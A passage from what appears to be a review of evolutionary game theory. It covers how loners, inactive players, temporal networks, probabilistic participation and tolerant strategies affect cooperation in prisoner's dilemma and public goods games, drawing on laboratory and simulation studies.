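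Inglis and colleagues then kept 12 cultures of cooperators and defectors, and 12 that also contained loners, for ten days, or about 50 generations. They shook the cultures constantly and moved a tenth of each to fresh liquid every day. Without loners, defectors had displaced the cooperators in 11 of the 12 cultures by the end. Some of these defectors were mutants that had arisen among the cooperators. With loners, all three strains survived in every culture and their shares cycled. The original cooperators were about six times as common as in the cultures without loners.

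Mutation also produced a fourth strategy, a defector that exploits the loner's pyoverdine. It beat the loner but lost heavily to the cooperator. When Inglis and colleagues grew all four strategies together for five days, the new defector became rare in all six cultures and died out in three, while the other strategies continued to cycle.

It is less clear how the loners help. In the mathematical model accompanying the experiment, loners protect cooperators by occupying nearby places that defectors would otherwise fill, so fewer cells share the pyoverdine. This works only if cells share it mostly with their neighbours, which is surprising in a shaken liquid. Inglis and colleagues suggest that the cells were dense enough to catch the molecules nearby, or that the shaking itself created small patches, but didn't test either idea.

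The result may matter for medicine. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* reviews the prospects for drugs that stop bacteria from making shared molecules. Resistant bacteria keep making these molecules, so they are cooperators that their drug-sensitive neighbours can exploit. Resistance should therefore die out. But if a loner strain is present, the resistant, sensitive and loner strains should cycle, and resistance would survive.

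### Fifty rounds and fifty generations

Among the students, a full cycle took no more than about ten rounds, so the experiment covered only a handful of cycles, too few to show whether they would continue, die down or widen. The average shares over all 20 groups hardly changed in the last 30 rounds, but they would also look steady if the groups kept cycling out of step with one another.

The students could also return to a strategy that nobody was using. If they could only copy one another, a population of 14 would soon lose a strategy for good, but a student who has seen no cooperation for several rounds can still try cooperating. Such experiments can show that the payoffs push people round the cycle, but not how long cooperation would last in a population that depends on copying or inheritance.

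The bacteria do inherit their strategies, but they don't stay limited to the original three. Within five days, new defectors had appeared among both the cooperators and the loners. These did little damage in 50 generations, but a longer experiment might well produce more harmful ones.

With human players, it is also unclear what the strategy is. Many players who left a partner did so because the partner had exploited them. Others might then learn or copy a rule from them, such as leaving anyone who defects, rather than a habit of staying out. The number of people who stay out in a given round would depend on both how many follow the rule and how often it applies.

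Semmann and colleagues' experiment also included absences unrelated to payoffs. In every round the computer left out eight of the 14 students, who could play again when it next picked them. These students were inactive players, with an activation probability a of 6/14, while others in the same experiment chose the loner's €1.25. This design can't be used to test how such absences affect cooperation, because the computer picked everyone equally often and always left out the same number.

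## Inactive players on networks

The computer in Semmann and colleagues' experiment left out every student equally often. Outside the laboratory, some people nearly always turn up and others rarely do. This matters on a network because a hub's absence affects far more players than anyone else's. Researchers who model inactive players have therefore looked mainly at how often each player takes part and whether the best-connected players are also the most active.

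### A prisoner's dilemma with absentees

Xia and colleagues place 10,000 players on a network in which the average player has four neighbours. They use both random and scale-free networks. Cooperators and defectors start out mixed at random and play the weak prisoner's dilemma. In each round:

1. Every player is active with its own activation probability a and inactive otherwise.
2. An active player plays all its neighbours, whether or not they are active, and adds up the payoffs. An inactive player earns zero.
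3. All players compare payoffs with a neighbour at the same time, and may copy one that earned more.

Because of the second step, an active defector next to an inactive cooperator still collects b from it, and an active cooperator still collects 1, even though the inactive player earns nothing. Inactivity therefore doesn't reduce the number of games that other players play. It only removes the inactive player's own payoff and, with it, the chance of being copied.

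Xia and colleagues distinguish inactive players from loners by describing inactivity as "a dynamically changing state of players rather than a strategy". They simulate only networks, on the grounds that activity patterns do not affect the outcome in a well-mixed population.

They assign the activation probabilities in two ways. In the first, they draw each player's probability from a distribution with many low values and a few high ones, regardless of how many neighbours the player has. In the second, which they use only on scale-free networks, they divide the player's number of neighbours by that of the largest hub. If the largest hub has 100 neighbours, it plays every round, while a player with 50 neighbours plays half of the rounds on average and a player with four plays one in 25. Only about 400 of the 10,000 players would then take part in an average round.

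### When hubs are absent at random

If players' activity is unrelated to their number of neighbours, the share of cooperators on scale-free networks is clearly smaller at low and moderate values of b than in the ordinary game, where everyone always plays. It is smallest when activity is most unequal, although it differs fairly little between the three activity distributions that Xia and colleagues tried. At high values of b, the gap to the ordinary game closes.

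The copying rule explains why absent hubs harm cooperation. Suppose b is 1.5 and a cooperating hub has 100 neighbours, 90 of them cooperators. When the hub plays, it earns 90. A defecting neighbour with four neighbours earns at most 6, so the hub has no reason to copy it. But when the hub misses a round it earns nothing, and any active neighbour with a positive payoff has earned more. If the hub then compares itself with a defector that earned 6, it copies that defector with a probability of 4 per cent. If the defector earned only 1.5, all of it from the absent hub, the probability is 1 per cent.

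These chances are small, so a hub that misses one round will probably still be a cooperator afterwards, but one that is absent for long periods faces the same risk repeatedly and eventually becomes a defector.

Neighbours also stop copying a hub when it is inactive. While it is active and earning 90, a defecting neighbour that earned 1.5 copies it with a probability of 59 per cent. Xia and colleagues consider this loss of influence the main one, since cooperation on scale-free networks depends on cooperating hubs.

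### Sudden collapses and slow recoveries

When activity increases with the number of neighbours, so that hubs are the most active players, the average level of cooperation is about the same as in the ordinary game. However, the share of cooperators repeatedly drops quickly and then recovers slowly, whereas in the ordinary game it settles and hardly changes. The swings are largest at intermediate temptation, for example at b = 1.9.

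Xia and colleagues followed the five best-connected players at b = 2 and found that cooperation dropped whenever one of them switched from cooperating to defecting. The largest hub is always active, so it is never exposed in the way just described. Smaller hubs miss some rounds, and those that miss more are more likely to set off a collapse. The times between collapses follow a power law, so most are short and a few are very long.

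The hub from the example also shows why cooperation falls faster than it recovers. If the hub starts to defect while 90 of its neighbours cooperate, it earns 135 in its next active round. A cooperating neighbour that earned 3 from other players copies it with a probability of 88 per cent, so most of the hub's cooperating neighbours soon defect too. The hub then earns little or nothing, and a cooperating neighbour with income from elsewhere can convert it back. But a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors earns nothing, so nobody copies it until some of its neighbours start to cooperate for other reasons.

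Between collapses, there are more cooperators than in the ordinary game. Players with few neighbours are now inactive most of the time, and Xia and colleagues argue that this hurts defectors more than cooperators. A poorly connected defector can exploit the cooperators around it and spread, but only in rounds when it plays. A poorly connected cooperator would hardly spread anyway, so it loses little by being inactive. In the simulations, the extra cooperation between collapses roughly makes up for the collapses themselves.

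### Random networks

On random networks, unequal activity does not reduce average cooperation, which stays at the level of the ordinary game and may be slightly higher at intermediate values of b. Defectors quickly convert inactive cooperators here too, which breaks up some clusters, but defectors also miss rounds and so invade less effectively. No single player is important enough for its absence to make cooperation collapse.

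Xia and colleagues expect lattices and small-world networks, which also lack prominent hubs, to behave in the same way. This seems plausible for the weak prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't hold for every game with inactive players. The outcome of a public goods game on a lattice, described below, depends strongly on how often people play.

### Activity that follows payoffs

In these simulations a player's activation probability never changes. *From degree-correlated to payoff-correlated activity for an optimal resolution of social dilemmas* (Aleta, Meloni and colleagues, 2016) adds to the model people's tendency to return to activities that go well for them. It keeps the game and the copying rule, and uses scale-free networks of 10,000 players with an average of 4.5 neighbours.

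Each player starts with an activation probability proportional to its number of neighbours. After every round, two things change that probability:

- The player compares its latest payoff with a weighted average of earlier ones, in which recent rounds count for more. If the latest payoff is higher, a moves towards 1, and if it is lower, a moves towards 0. A player remembers as many rounds as it has neighbours, so hubs have the longest memories.
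- A pull in the opposite direction brings a back towards its starting value. The further a has strayed, the stronger the pull.

Aleta and colleagues compare the rule to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy for repeated games in which a player repeats a move that gave a good payoff and changes one that didn't. An inactive player gets a payoff of zero, so missing a round counts as a bad result and makes the player even less likely to take part. The player eventually returns because the rule also pulls its likelihood of taking part back towards the starting value.

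The decay rate sets both how strongly a player's activation probability responds to payoffs and how strongly it is pulled back towards its starting value. In Aleta and colleagues' formula, a higher rate mostly slows the return to the starting value, although they describe it as speeding the return. Suppose a player's activation probability is 0.3 above its starting value. The pull closes about 50 per cent of that gap per round at a rate of 1, about 6 per cent at a rate of 4 and less than half a per cent at a rate of 8. A higher rate also makes each response to payoffs smaller, but it weakens the pull much more. This fits the simulations, in which activity departed further from its starting pattern as the rate increased.

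At a rate of 1, payoffs hardly matter, and the sudden collapses occur as before. At 4 and 8, the collapses gradually disappear. But cooperation between collapses also falls as the rate rises, so an intermediate rate gives the best results. Aleta and colleagues found the optimum at 4 when b was 2.4 and at 5 when b was 3. At b = 1.5 there was no optimum, and at b = 2 it was barely visible.

The benefit is greatest under the strongest temptation. At b = 3, cooperators died out when everybody always played. About 10 per cent of players cooperated when activity depended only on the number of neighbours, and up to 20 per cent did with payoff-driven activity at a rate of 4. Even fixed activity levels are better for cooperators here than full participation, so the two effects that cancelled out in the results of Xia and colleagues evidently don't cancel at every temptation. But when b is above 2,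 as it is here, more cooperation doesn't raise a pair's combined payoff.

Surprisingly, this rule helps even though it makes the hubs less active. Players with few neighbours also play less, while those with a middling number play more. Aleta and colleagues explain that players in this middle group are often directly connected to hubs. When they are active and cooperate, they protect those hubs from turning to defection. At a rate of 8, the hubs and the middle group still cooperate, but many poorly connected players defect, so total cooperation is lower than at 4.

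This explanation fits the pattern of who cooperated, but it is based on comparing simulations with different decay rates. Changing the rate alters the activity of every group, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from the middle group.

### Absentees who share the public good

In the prisoner's dilemma models, an inactive player earns nothing and is easy to convert. *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation* instead studies a public goods game, played in groups of five on a square lattice of 10,000 players, in which an inactive player keeps its strategy and active neighbours can copy that strategy. The inactive player also receives a small allowance σ from the public good if at least one active member of the group contributes.

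The allowance comes out of the pool. If S of the N members of a group are active and n of them cooperate, with n at least 1, the payoffs are

active defector: [rn − σ(N − S)] / S

active cooperator: [rn − σ(N − S)] / S − 1

inactive player: σ.

If no active member cooperates, everyone earns zero. If fewer than two members are active, no game takes place. A player adds up its payoffs from the five groups it belongs to. The table shows one game with r = 3.75 and σ = 0.5 in which two of the five members are inactive.

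| Active members | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Inactive player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cooperators | 2.42 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 cooperators, 1 defector | 1.17 | 2.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 cooperator, 2 defectors | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 defectors | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a loner would still earn 0.50. The inactive players get nothing, because their income depends on other players' contributions. In that respect they are free riders, although they take less than an active defector.

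In the simplest version of the model, all players have the same activation probability a, and chance alone decides who is active. Cooperation is highest at intermediate activity. When players are active less than about a tenth of the time, cooperators die out. As a rises from there to about 0.5, the r needed for everyone to end up cooperating falls. Above 0.5, the r cooperators need to survive hardly changes, but the r they need to take over completely rises again.

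At r = 3.75 and σ = 0.5, cooperation first falls and then recovers, whether players are active 40 or 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, the defectors link up into a net that cuts the cooperators into small, separate patches. At 40 per cent, the patterns on the lattice suggest that inactive players slow the spread of defection, because they can't adopt it while they are out, and so protect the cooperators behind them. The cooperators' clusters grow together, leaving only scattered defectors.

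Cooperators must gain from the absences themselves rather than from the allowance, because when σ rises from 0.5 to 1, they need a larger r and the best activation probability is higher. The gain would presumably be larger if absentees received nothing.

In this model, more noise (a higher K) steadily reduces cooperation when everyone always plays, but it can increase cooperation when players are active only a quarter or half of the time.

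### Day and night

Absences often follow a daily schedule because people sleep at night, and when night falls depends on where they live. A second version of the lattice model divides time into days of 24 units and gives each player a number of active periods per day. A player's clock runs later the further the player is from a reference point near the centre, so neighbours tend to be active together while players in distant regions are inactive.

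With these schedules, the minimum r that cooperators need to survive no longer depends on how often people play. It is about 3.62 when σ is 0.5 and about 3.75 when σ is 1. Cooperation can survive even when players are active less than a tenth of the time, whereas it fails at that level of activity when absences are random. At r = 4, with an average activation probability of 0.1, the whole population ended up cooperating. Above the minimum r, the share of cooperators generally falls as activity rises, so here low activity is better for cooperation than intermediate activity.

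Low activity supports cooperation when neighbours are active at the same times, because cooperators need other cooperators to play with. If each player is active at random a tenth of the time, an active player usually finds all four neighbours inactive. If neighbours are active together, most of them take part in the few games that are played.

The schedules also affect the shape of the clusters. While a region is active, cooperators at the edge of a cluster spread outwards in narrow, cross-shaped spurs. When the neighbours of these exposed cooperators go inactive, nearby defectors that are still active exploit and convert the cooperators. The remaining cluster is compact, with smooth edges that resist defectors better the next day, as they do in lattice games without inactivity. Lower activity leads to fewer, larger and smoother clusters.

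### Hubs that collect while they are away

On random and small-world networks, unlike on the lattice, the public goods game with random absences has no intermediate optimum, and frequent play doesn't hinder cooperation. On scale-free networks, cooperation fails altogether.

Inactive hubs are again the cause, but for a different reason than in the prisoner's dilemma. There, an absent hub earns nothing and may turn into a defector, whereas here it keeps its strategy and receives an allowance σ from every group in which an active player contributes. A hub with 100 neighbours belongs to 101 groups, so with σ = 0.5 it can collect up to 50.5 per round. If it is a defector, its less connected neighbours copy it because of its very high payoff. The effect of an absent hub therefore depends on what it earns and on whether it can change its strategy while inactive.

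### Links that come and go

Other models use temporal networks, in which the set of players stays the same while the links between them appear and disappear. A player with no links at a given moment is in effect inactive. It earns nothing and nobody can copy it, but it also has nobody to copy, so it keeps its strategy.

*Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses records of face-to-face contacts at a scientific conference, in an office in France and at a high school in Marseilles in two years. Li and colleagues split each record into windows of one to 24 hours and linked two people in a window if they met during it. The players played a fixed number of rounds of the weak prisoner's dilemma on each window's network before moving on to the next. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same game on a static network containing all the contacts in the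 record.

The intermittent links produced more cooperation than the static network at almost every value of b, over a wide range of rounds per window. This was true even with short windows, in which each network had few links and little room for clusters. They did not increase cooperation when the links changed after only a few rounds, before clusters of cooperators could form. Li and colleagues use this exception to explain why an earlier study, which allowed one game per network, concluded that changing contacts favour selfishness.

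They also measured how much the network changes from one window to the next. For each pair of successive windows, they divided the number of links that appear or disappear by the number present in at least one of the two. If both windows have 100 links and they share 50, then 100 of the 150 links change, which gives 0.67. A static network scores 0, and one that replaces all its links scores 1. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values.

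### Bursts of activity

People's contacts are bursty, with short periods of intense activity between long silences. To test how this affects cooperation, Li and colleagues shuffled the times and partners of the recorded contacts, which removed the bursts. Cooperation rose in nearly every case. They conclude that bursts make it harder for cooperators to form stable clusters, because people in the same cluster are active at different times. This agrees with the lattice simulations, where neighbours who were active at the same times cooperated more.

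Their theoretical argument treats defection like an infection. Active players form links with others chosen at random, and each contact carries a fixed chance that a cooperator turns into a defector. Defectors can then spread once the product of their contacts and that chance, relative to the rate at which they turn back, exceeds

2 / (1 + √(1 + V/m²)),

where m is the average activation probability and V its variance. If everybody is equally active, the threshold is 1. If half the players are active 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, it drops to about 0.88, so unequal activity makes it easier for defection to take hold.

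The formula leaves out payoffs, so strictly it is a theory of how behaviour spreads by contact, not of the game. Li and colleagues also derive it from differences between players, but when they apply it to their data they use variation in the whole population's average activity between windows. The calculated threshold is highest for windows of intermediate length, in line with the simulations, but this is weaker support than it appears.

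Two papers from 2025 model players or links that switch on and off for periods of random length, and they reach opposite conclusions about how much activity is best. In both, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to raise each partner's. Cooperation counts as favoured if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

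Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Network Modelling with Power-law Activating Patterns and Its Evolutionary Dynamics*, switch the players. The lengths of the active and inactive periods follow power laws, so most are short and a few are very long, and only active neighbours play and copy one another. For a large network in which everyone has k neighbours, their condition for cooperation says that the benefit must be more than

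k / [1 − (1 − a)^k]

times the cost, where a is the share of time a player is active. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of k neighbours is active. With four neighbours, the benefit must be 4 times the cost if everybody is always active, about 4.1 times if players are active 62 per cent of the time, and about 4.3 times if they are active 49 per cent of the time. So inactivity makes cooperation slightly harder. The formula matched simulations with four and eight neighbours, but with 12 and 16 cooperators did better than it predicts.

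Zeng and colleagues also ran simulations on four real networks, of dolphins, American states, Twitter users and scientists. Cooperation was easier when players were active 62 per cent of the time than when they were active 49 per cent of the time. More activity also keeps a network connected. In networks with hubs, a single inactive hub can leave its neighbours in separate fragments, while small-world networks are less fragile.

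Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies*, switch links rather than players on and off. They simulated 100 players, each with the same number of neighbours. With permanent links and four neighbours each, the benefit must be about 4.3 times the cost for cooperation to be favoured. The threshold rises to 6.7 times with six neighbours and 9.3 times with eight. Intermittent links lowered all three thresholds, most of all when links were seldom active and players had many neighbours.

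One difference is that an inactive player loses all its links at once, whereas a player whose links switch on and off independently usually keeps some of them. The simulations also use different networks and comparisons. The one with inactive players compares two levels of activity on small, irregular networks, while the one with intermittent links compares intermittent and permanent links on regular networks. Without a simulation that changes only one of these things, the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

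Li and colleagues compared bursty contacts with equally intermittent contacts spread more evenly, and found that bursts harm cooperation. The study of switching links found that bursty links help cooperation, but it compared intermittent links with permanent ones. Both findings can hold because intermittent contact can help cooperation even if it would help more without the bursts.

### Playing and copying

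When a link is missing, two neighbours can neither play nor copy each other. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026) separates these two effects with a model in which everyone plays the same neighbours throughout, while the links through which players can see and copy one another appear and disappear.

The changing links were based on recorded contacts in an office, a high school and a village. In all three cases, cooperation required a lower benefit-to-cost ratio than when players could always copy all their neighbours. The required ratio was lower when fewer links were available for copying at a time. Even when these links changed rapidly, every ten rounds, the required ratio stayed about the same or fell. Rapid changes could suppress cooperation when the links for playing changed too, which suggests that the harm from rapidly changing contacts comes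 mainly from interrupted games.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether having fewer neighbours to copy helps cooperation because players get less information or because some get less than others. They used a lattice in which each player plays eight neighbours. If everyone can copy all eight, the benefit must be 20.44 times the cost for cooperation to be favoured. The threshold is the same if everyone can copy only four or six of them, but it falls when some players can copy many neighbours and others few, even if the average number stays the same. Sparse links therefore help because they make access to information unequal.

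The separation also helps explain two results about hubs that seem to conflict. Xia and colleagues found that inactive hubs cause collapses, but Meng, McAvoy and Li (2024), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, conclude that cooperation on temporal networks does best when hubs have low priority in interactions. A likely reason is that a hub without links can't copy anyone, so it keeps its strategy while it is out of the game. In the model of Xia and colleagues, an inactive hub can still copy its neighbours, and is more likely to because it earns no payoff.

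Temporal networks can also favour cooperation without the clusters it usually depends on. In *Promoting collective intelligence*, Tian, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared network structures and found that single stars, in which one player is linked to several others who are not linked to each other, did better than networks with clusters.

### Laboratory tests

Laboratory evidence on imposed inactivity seems to be lacking. Xia and colleagues (2015) and Aleta and colleagues (2016) recommended experiments with people, and Li and colleagues (2020) still listed experiments with changing and bursty contacts as future work.

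The experiments that the first two research groups proposed would let players choose to leave the game, as in the entry and exit experiments with pairs of strangers. Players would probably leave because of their payoffs or their partners' behaviour. In a test of imposed inactivity, the computer would have to decide who sits out. Three groups of participants could play on networks with hubs. In the first group, everyone would always take part. In the second, the computer would often leave out the hubs, and in the third, it would leave out poorly connected players equally often. If the models of Xia and colleagues are right, cooperation should be lower and less stable in the second group than in the other two.

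The result would also depend on whether participants change strategy while they are out. In the model of Xia and colleagues, a cooperator that misses a round may return as a defector because it earned nothing and a neighbour earned something. A person whom a computer left out would know why they earned nothing and might see no reason to change. The public goods model, in which absentees keep their strategy, may describe that person better. In that model, moderate absence on a lattice helps cooperation.

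Hubs may also matter less among people than in the simulations. The collapses occur because neighbours copy a hub with a high total payoff. Aleta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether network structure plays a key role in human cooperation. If a higher payoff isn't enough to make people copy a well-connected neighbour, a group would lose a partner in many games when a hub is absent, but cooperation around the hub wouldn't collapse.

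## Models between a strategy and a temporary state

In models of imposed inactivity, players miss games regardless of their strategy, while a loner stays out of every game until it copies another strategy. Much ordinary absence fits neither description. People skip some meetings, leave a group with too many free riders, or miss an opportunity because they are still busy with the last one. Models of such behaviour differ in what players inherit or copy and in why a player misses a particular game.

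| Model | What players inherit or copy | What varies between games | What decides who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic participation | How much to contribute and how often to take part | Whether a player turns up | Chance, at the player's own rate |
| Tolerance | A strategy that may include a rule for leaving | The number of defectors in the group | The player, after looking at the group |
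| Learned participation | Whether to contribute | How willing a player is to join | The player, in response to past payoffs |
| Time constraints | Whether to contribute | How long a player is unavailable | The strategies of both players in the last game |

### Taking part some of the time

Sasaki, Okada and Unemi, in *Evolution of cooperation in public goods games with probabilistic participation* (2008), treat partial participation as a way to spread risk. Each player joins a public goods game with an inherited probability and takes the loner's payoff σ the rest of the time. In 2007 the same three researchers had compared two strategies of this kind, a cooperator that takes part with probability a_C and a defector that takes part with probability a_D. Their expected payoffs are

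W_C = a_C P_c + (1 − a_C)σ

W_D = a_D P_d + (1 − a_D)σ,

where P_c and P_d are the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector who turn up. As in the standard game, P_d exceeds P_c by F(z), where z is the share of people who stay out. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, z = 1 − a_C x − a_D(1 − x).

The outcome depends on whether each strategy can spread when it is rare. A few defectors spread among cooperators if a_D(P_d − σ) is greater than a_C(P_c − σ), and a few cooperators spread among defectors if a_D(P_d − σ) is the smaller of the two. In a population of cooperators, those who participate earn on average (r − 1 − σ)(1 − z^(N−1)) more than σ. In a population of defectors, those who participate earn on average σ(1 − z^(N−1)) less than σ.

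If both strategies can spread when rare, they coexist. If neither can, the population is bistable, meaning that either strategy wins if it starts out common enough. If only one can, it takes over. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, all of these outcomes occur:

| Cooperators take part | Defectors take part | Outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Cooperators take over | 1.35 |
| 80% | 80% | Defectors take over | 0.20 |
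| 90% | 50% | Cooperators win if they start above about 48%, defectors if below | 1.90 or 0.53 |
| 30% | 60% | 79% cooperators, 21% defectors | 1.09 |
| 60% | 90% | 28% cooperators, 72% defectors | 0.52 |

When cooperators and defectors take part equally often, the share of people who stay out does not depend on the mix of the two. Cooperators then win if participation is below about 54 per cent, the level at which F(z) is zero, and defectors win if it is higher.

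When cooperators take part more often than defectors, as in the third row, they gain more than defectors do in a population of cooperators but lose more in a population of defectors. Each strategy therefore does best when already common. When defectors take part more often, they gain more in a population of cooperators but lose more in a population of defectors, so each strategy does best when rare and the two coexist.

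In the fourth row, everyone earns more than σ. In the basic loner model, this gain would draw loners into the game until it disappeared, but here the population contains only the two mixed strategies. Groups are small enough that a cooperator earns about 1.30 when it participates and a defector only 1.15, but defectors participate twice as often, so both average 1.09. A loner would earn 1, so it couldn't spread.

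Coexistence doesn't guarantee this gain. In the last row, more people turn up, groups are larger, and both strategies earn about half of what a loner would.

### Absence by accident

In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (Ginsberg and Fu, 2018), cooperators and defectors miss games equally often because of accidents, such as a flooded road on the way to a hunt. Players inherit only whether to cooperate, and everyone has the same activation probability *a*. Absentees receive a payoff σ, which doesn't affect the competition between the strategies because cooperators and defectors receive it equally often.

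Ginsberg and Fu calculate how large r must be for selection to favour cooperation in a finite population that uses the Fermi rule. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than it would be by luck alone. For 100 players and groups of up to five, their formula gives:

| Activation probability | r must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.21 |
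| 80% | 4.15 |
| 50% | 2.94 |
| 20% | 2.28 |

As *a* approaches zero, the threshold falls to about 2.02. Absences unrelated to payoffs can therefore affect group size the way loners do, provided the absentees' places stay empty.

Ginsberg and Fu also find that the threshold is higher than in a compulsory game with the same average number of players. If five people receive an invitation and each turns up half the time, the average attendance is 2.5. But a player who turns up is joined by two of the other four on average, making a group of three. The return on a contribution depends on the group size that participants experience.

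### When the probabilities evolve

The gain above σ in the fourth row of the table lasts only if players can't change how often they take part. A cooperator that took part 60 per cent of the time instead of 30 would earn about 1.18 while everyone else earned 1.09, so its strategy would spread.

The 2008 model lets both habits evolve. Each player has a level of investment c between 0 and 1 and an activation probability a. Sasaki and colleagues use adaptive dynamics, a method that assumes that everyone has nearly the same strategy and that slight variants appear one at a time and replace it if they earn more. The population then changes as follows:

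dc/dt = −a F(1 − a)

da/dt = [(r − 1)c − σ][1 − (1 − a)^(N−1)].

Investment falls when so many people take part that defecting earns more than cooperating, and rises when few take part. Participation rises when the average investment c is above σ/(r − 1), because joining then yields more than σ, and falls when c is below that value. With the parameters used above, investment and participation both stay constant when everyone invests half a unit and takes part 54 per cent of the time. The population moves in closed loops around this point.

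This is another form of the loner cycle, in which all the players change their habits together. At the balance point, everyone again earns σ.

Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015), in *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, simulated this model with 10,000 players who copy others with higher payoffs and occasionally change their own habits slightly. At the start, nobody invested or took part. While nobody plays, investment levels don't affect payoffs, so they drift at random. Once some players' investment levels had drifted above one half, those who also took part more often could profit from one another, and participation rose quickly.

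The population then circled the balance point. Wide loops brought participation back near zero, where the drift began again. With narrower loops, the population reached the balance point, in one run after about 70,000 steps. The theory for a uniform population, however, predicts that it would circle forever.

Selection is very weak near the balance point, so players' strategies gradually spread out into what Sasaki and colleagues call a "cloud". In one run, it split into two clusters, one close to full cooperation and the other close to full defection. The cloud lasted only as long as players who invested more took part less. When a cluster that maintained this pattern died out by chance, the population soon became nearly uniform again.

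The pattern matters partly because, in the calculation with two fixed strategies, cooperators and defectors can coexist if the cooperators take part less often than the defectors. If the cooperators take part more often, each strategy does best when common, and one drives out the other.

Most models of cooperation leave aside why a population contains distinct cooperators and defectors. In these simulations, both types arise from players with nearly identical habits, although the types don't last.

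The number of players in a game also matters. Ginsberg and Fu let the chances of missing a game and of cooperating evolve together in two-player games, and their analysis suggests that the population tends towards defection and complete non-participation. The equations above explain why in a large population. For N = 2, investment falls at a rate of a²(1 − r/2), which is always positive because r must be below 2 for a dilemma. Lower participation slows the decline in cooperation but never reverses it, just as loners in a well-mixed population don't help cooperators in two-player games. But once everyone stays out, cooperation can drift back because it doesn't lower anyone's payoff, and participating cooperators can then return.

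Chen and Szolnoki (2016), in *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that when participation depends only on chance, structured populations such as lattices support cooperation no better than well-mixed ones. They therefore also required a player's wealth to exceed a threshold before it can join, so that participation depends on how well the player has done as well as on chance.

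### Leaving a group with too many defectors

A loner gives up the profits from good groups to avoid bad ones. *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2015) adds a fourth strategy to cooperators, defectors and loners that avoids this loss. Tolerant players contribute if the number of defectors in their group is below a threshold H, and otherwise withdraw and collect σ. They pay a cost γ in every game to learn the number of defectors, even if they then withdraw.

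Players inherit a strategy that includes a rule for when to take part, but whether they take part in a given game depends on the group. A tolerant player can therefore cooperate in one game and act as a loner in the next. Exiters, in contrast, leave their partners regardless of how those partners behave.

Consider a group of five with r = 3, σ = 1, H = 2 and γ = 0.04:

| Group | Tolerant player earns | Defector earns |
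|---|---|---|
| 5 tolerant players | 1.96 | – |
| 4 tolerant players, 1 defector | 1.36 | 2.40 |
| 3 tolerant players, 2 defectors | 0.96 | 0 |

One defector does very well, but a second makes all the tolerant players withdraw, leaving nothing to exploit, so defectors profit only when they are rare. A well-mixed population of only these two strategies settles at a stable mixture of about 93 per cent tolerant players and 7 per cent defectors. Everyone then earns about 1.80 on average, close to the 2 they would earn if everyone cooperated.

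That is much more than the σ that players average in the basic loner model, because tolerant players keep the profits from good groups.

Tolerant players need defectors, because without defectors an ordinary cooperator always does better by avoiding the cost of checking. In the mixture just described, a cooperator saves 0.04 per game by not checking, but loses about 0.043 per game on average because it is sometimes the only contributor in a group with two or more defectors. It therefore does slightly worse than a tolerant player. If the cost of checking were slightly higher, cooperators could spread in this mixture.

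The outcome depends strongly on H. With H = 1, tolerant players withdraw if they see even one defector. Szolnoki and Chen found that in a well-mixed population this strategy can't last, even if checking reduces their payoff only slightly. It may displace first the loners and then the defectors, but once the defectors are gone, cooperators replace it. The only stable outcome is the usual cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners.

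With H = 2, tolerant players can replace the loners in the cycle or coexist with only defectors. With H = 4, they withdraw only if all the others in the group defect, so they are nearly as easy to exploit as ordinary cooperators and survive under fewer conditions. Average payoffs were highest at H = 2. The outcome in a well-mixed population also depends on the initial mix of strategies.

Szolnoki and Chen repeated the analysis on square lattices with up to 6,400 sites on each side. When the checking cost was too high, tolerant players died out, and the remaining strategies behaved as in the loner model. At lower costs, even players with H = 1 survived in some conditions, by taking over the loners' role in the cycle. With a higher threshold, tolerant players and defectors could again coexist without any other strategy. Moderately tolerant players survived at the highest checking costs.

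In this model, tolerant players know how many others in the group are defectors before deciding whether to contribute, which nobody in the basic loner model knows. The cost γ represents the effort of finding out, but the model doesn't allow for mistakes or for defectors who hide their intentions.

### Leaving a repeated game

In repeated games, players can leave after seeing how others behave. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Wardil and Amaral, 2018) describes earlier work in which players who leave a partner after a defection can coexist with defectors. Such models combine several mechanisms, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from leaving. Wardil and Amaral therefore study players who leave for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour.

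In one model, ten players from a well-mixed population of 100 start a repeated public goods game. After each round, each player continues with a fixed probability, and those who leave can't return. The game ends when fewer than two players remain or after a maximum number of rounds. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and those with higher total payoffs are more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherit only this behaviour, and chance decides when each player leaves.

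As players leave, the group shrinks, and once it has fewer than about r players, cooperators gain the same advantage from small groups as in the loner model.

If the probability of continuing is too low, the game ends after very few rounds. If it is too high, the group is still large when the last round arrives. Cooperation does best in between, at a probability of

(1/M)^(1/(n − 1)),

where M is the initial size of the group and n the maximum number of rounds. At this probability, the average group has shrunk to one player just as the last round arrives. For ten players it is about 0.77 if the maximum is 10 rounds and 0.98 if it is 100. With r = 8, a maximum of 10 rounds and the best continuation probability, the average group is small enough to favour cooperators from the third round on.

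The mechanism works because cooperators and defectors leave equally often. The result might be different if players could decide when to leave. Wardil and Amaral point out that defectors would have no reason to go, because they never lose anything by taking part. Only cooperators would want to leave, and the share of defectors in the remaining groups would grow.

### Learning whether to join

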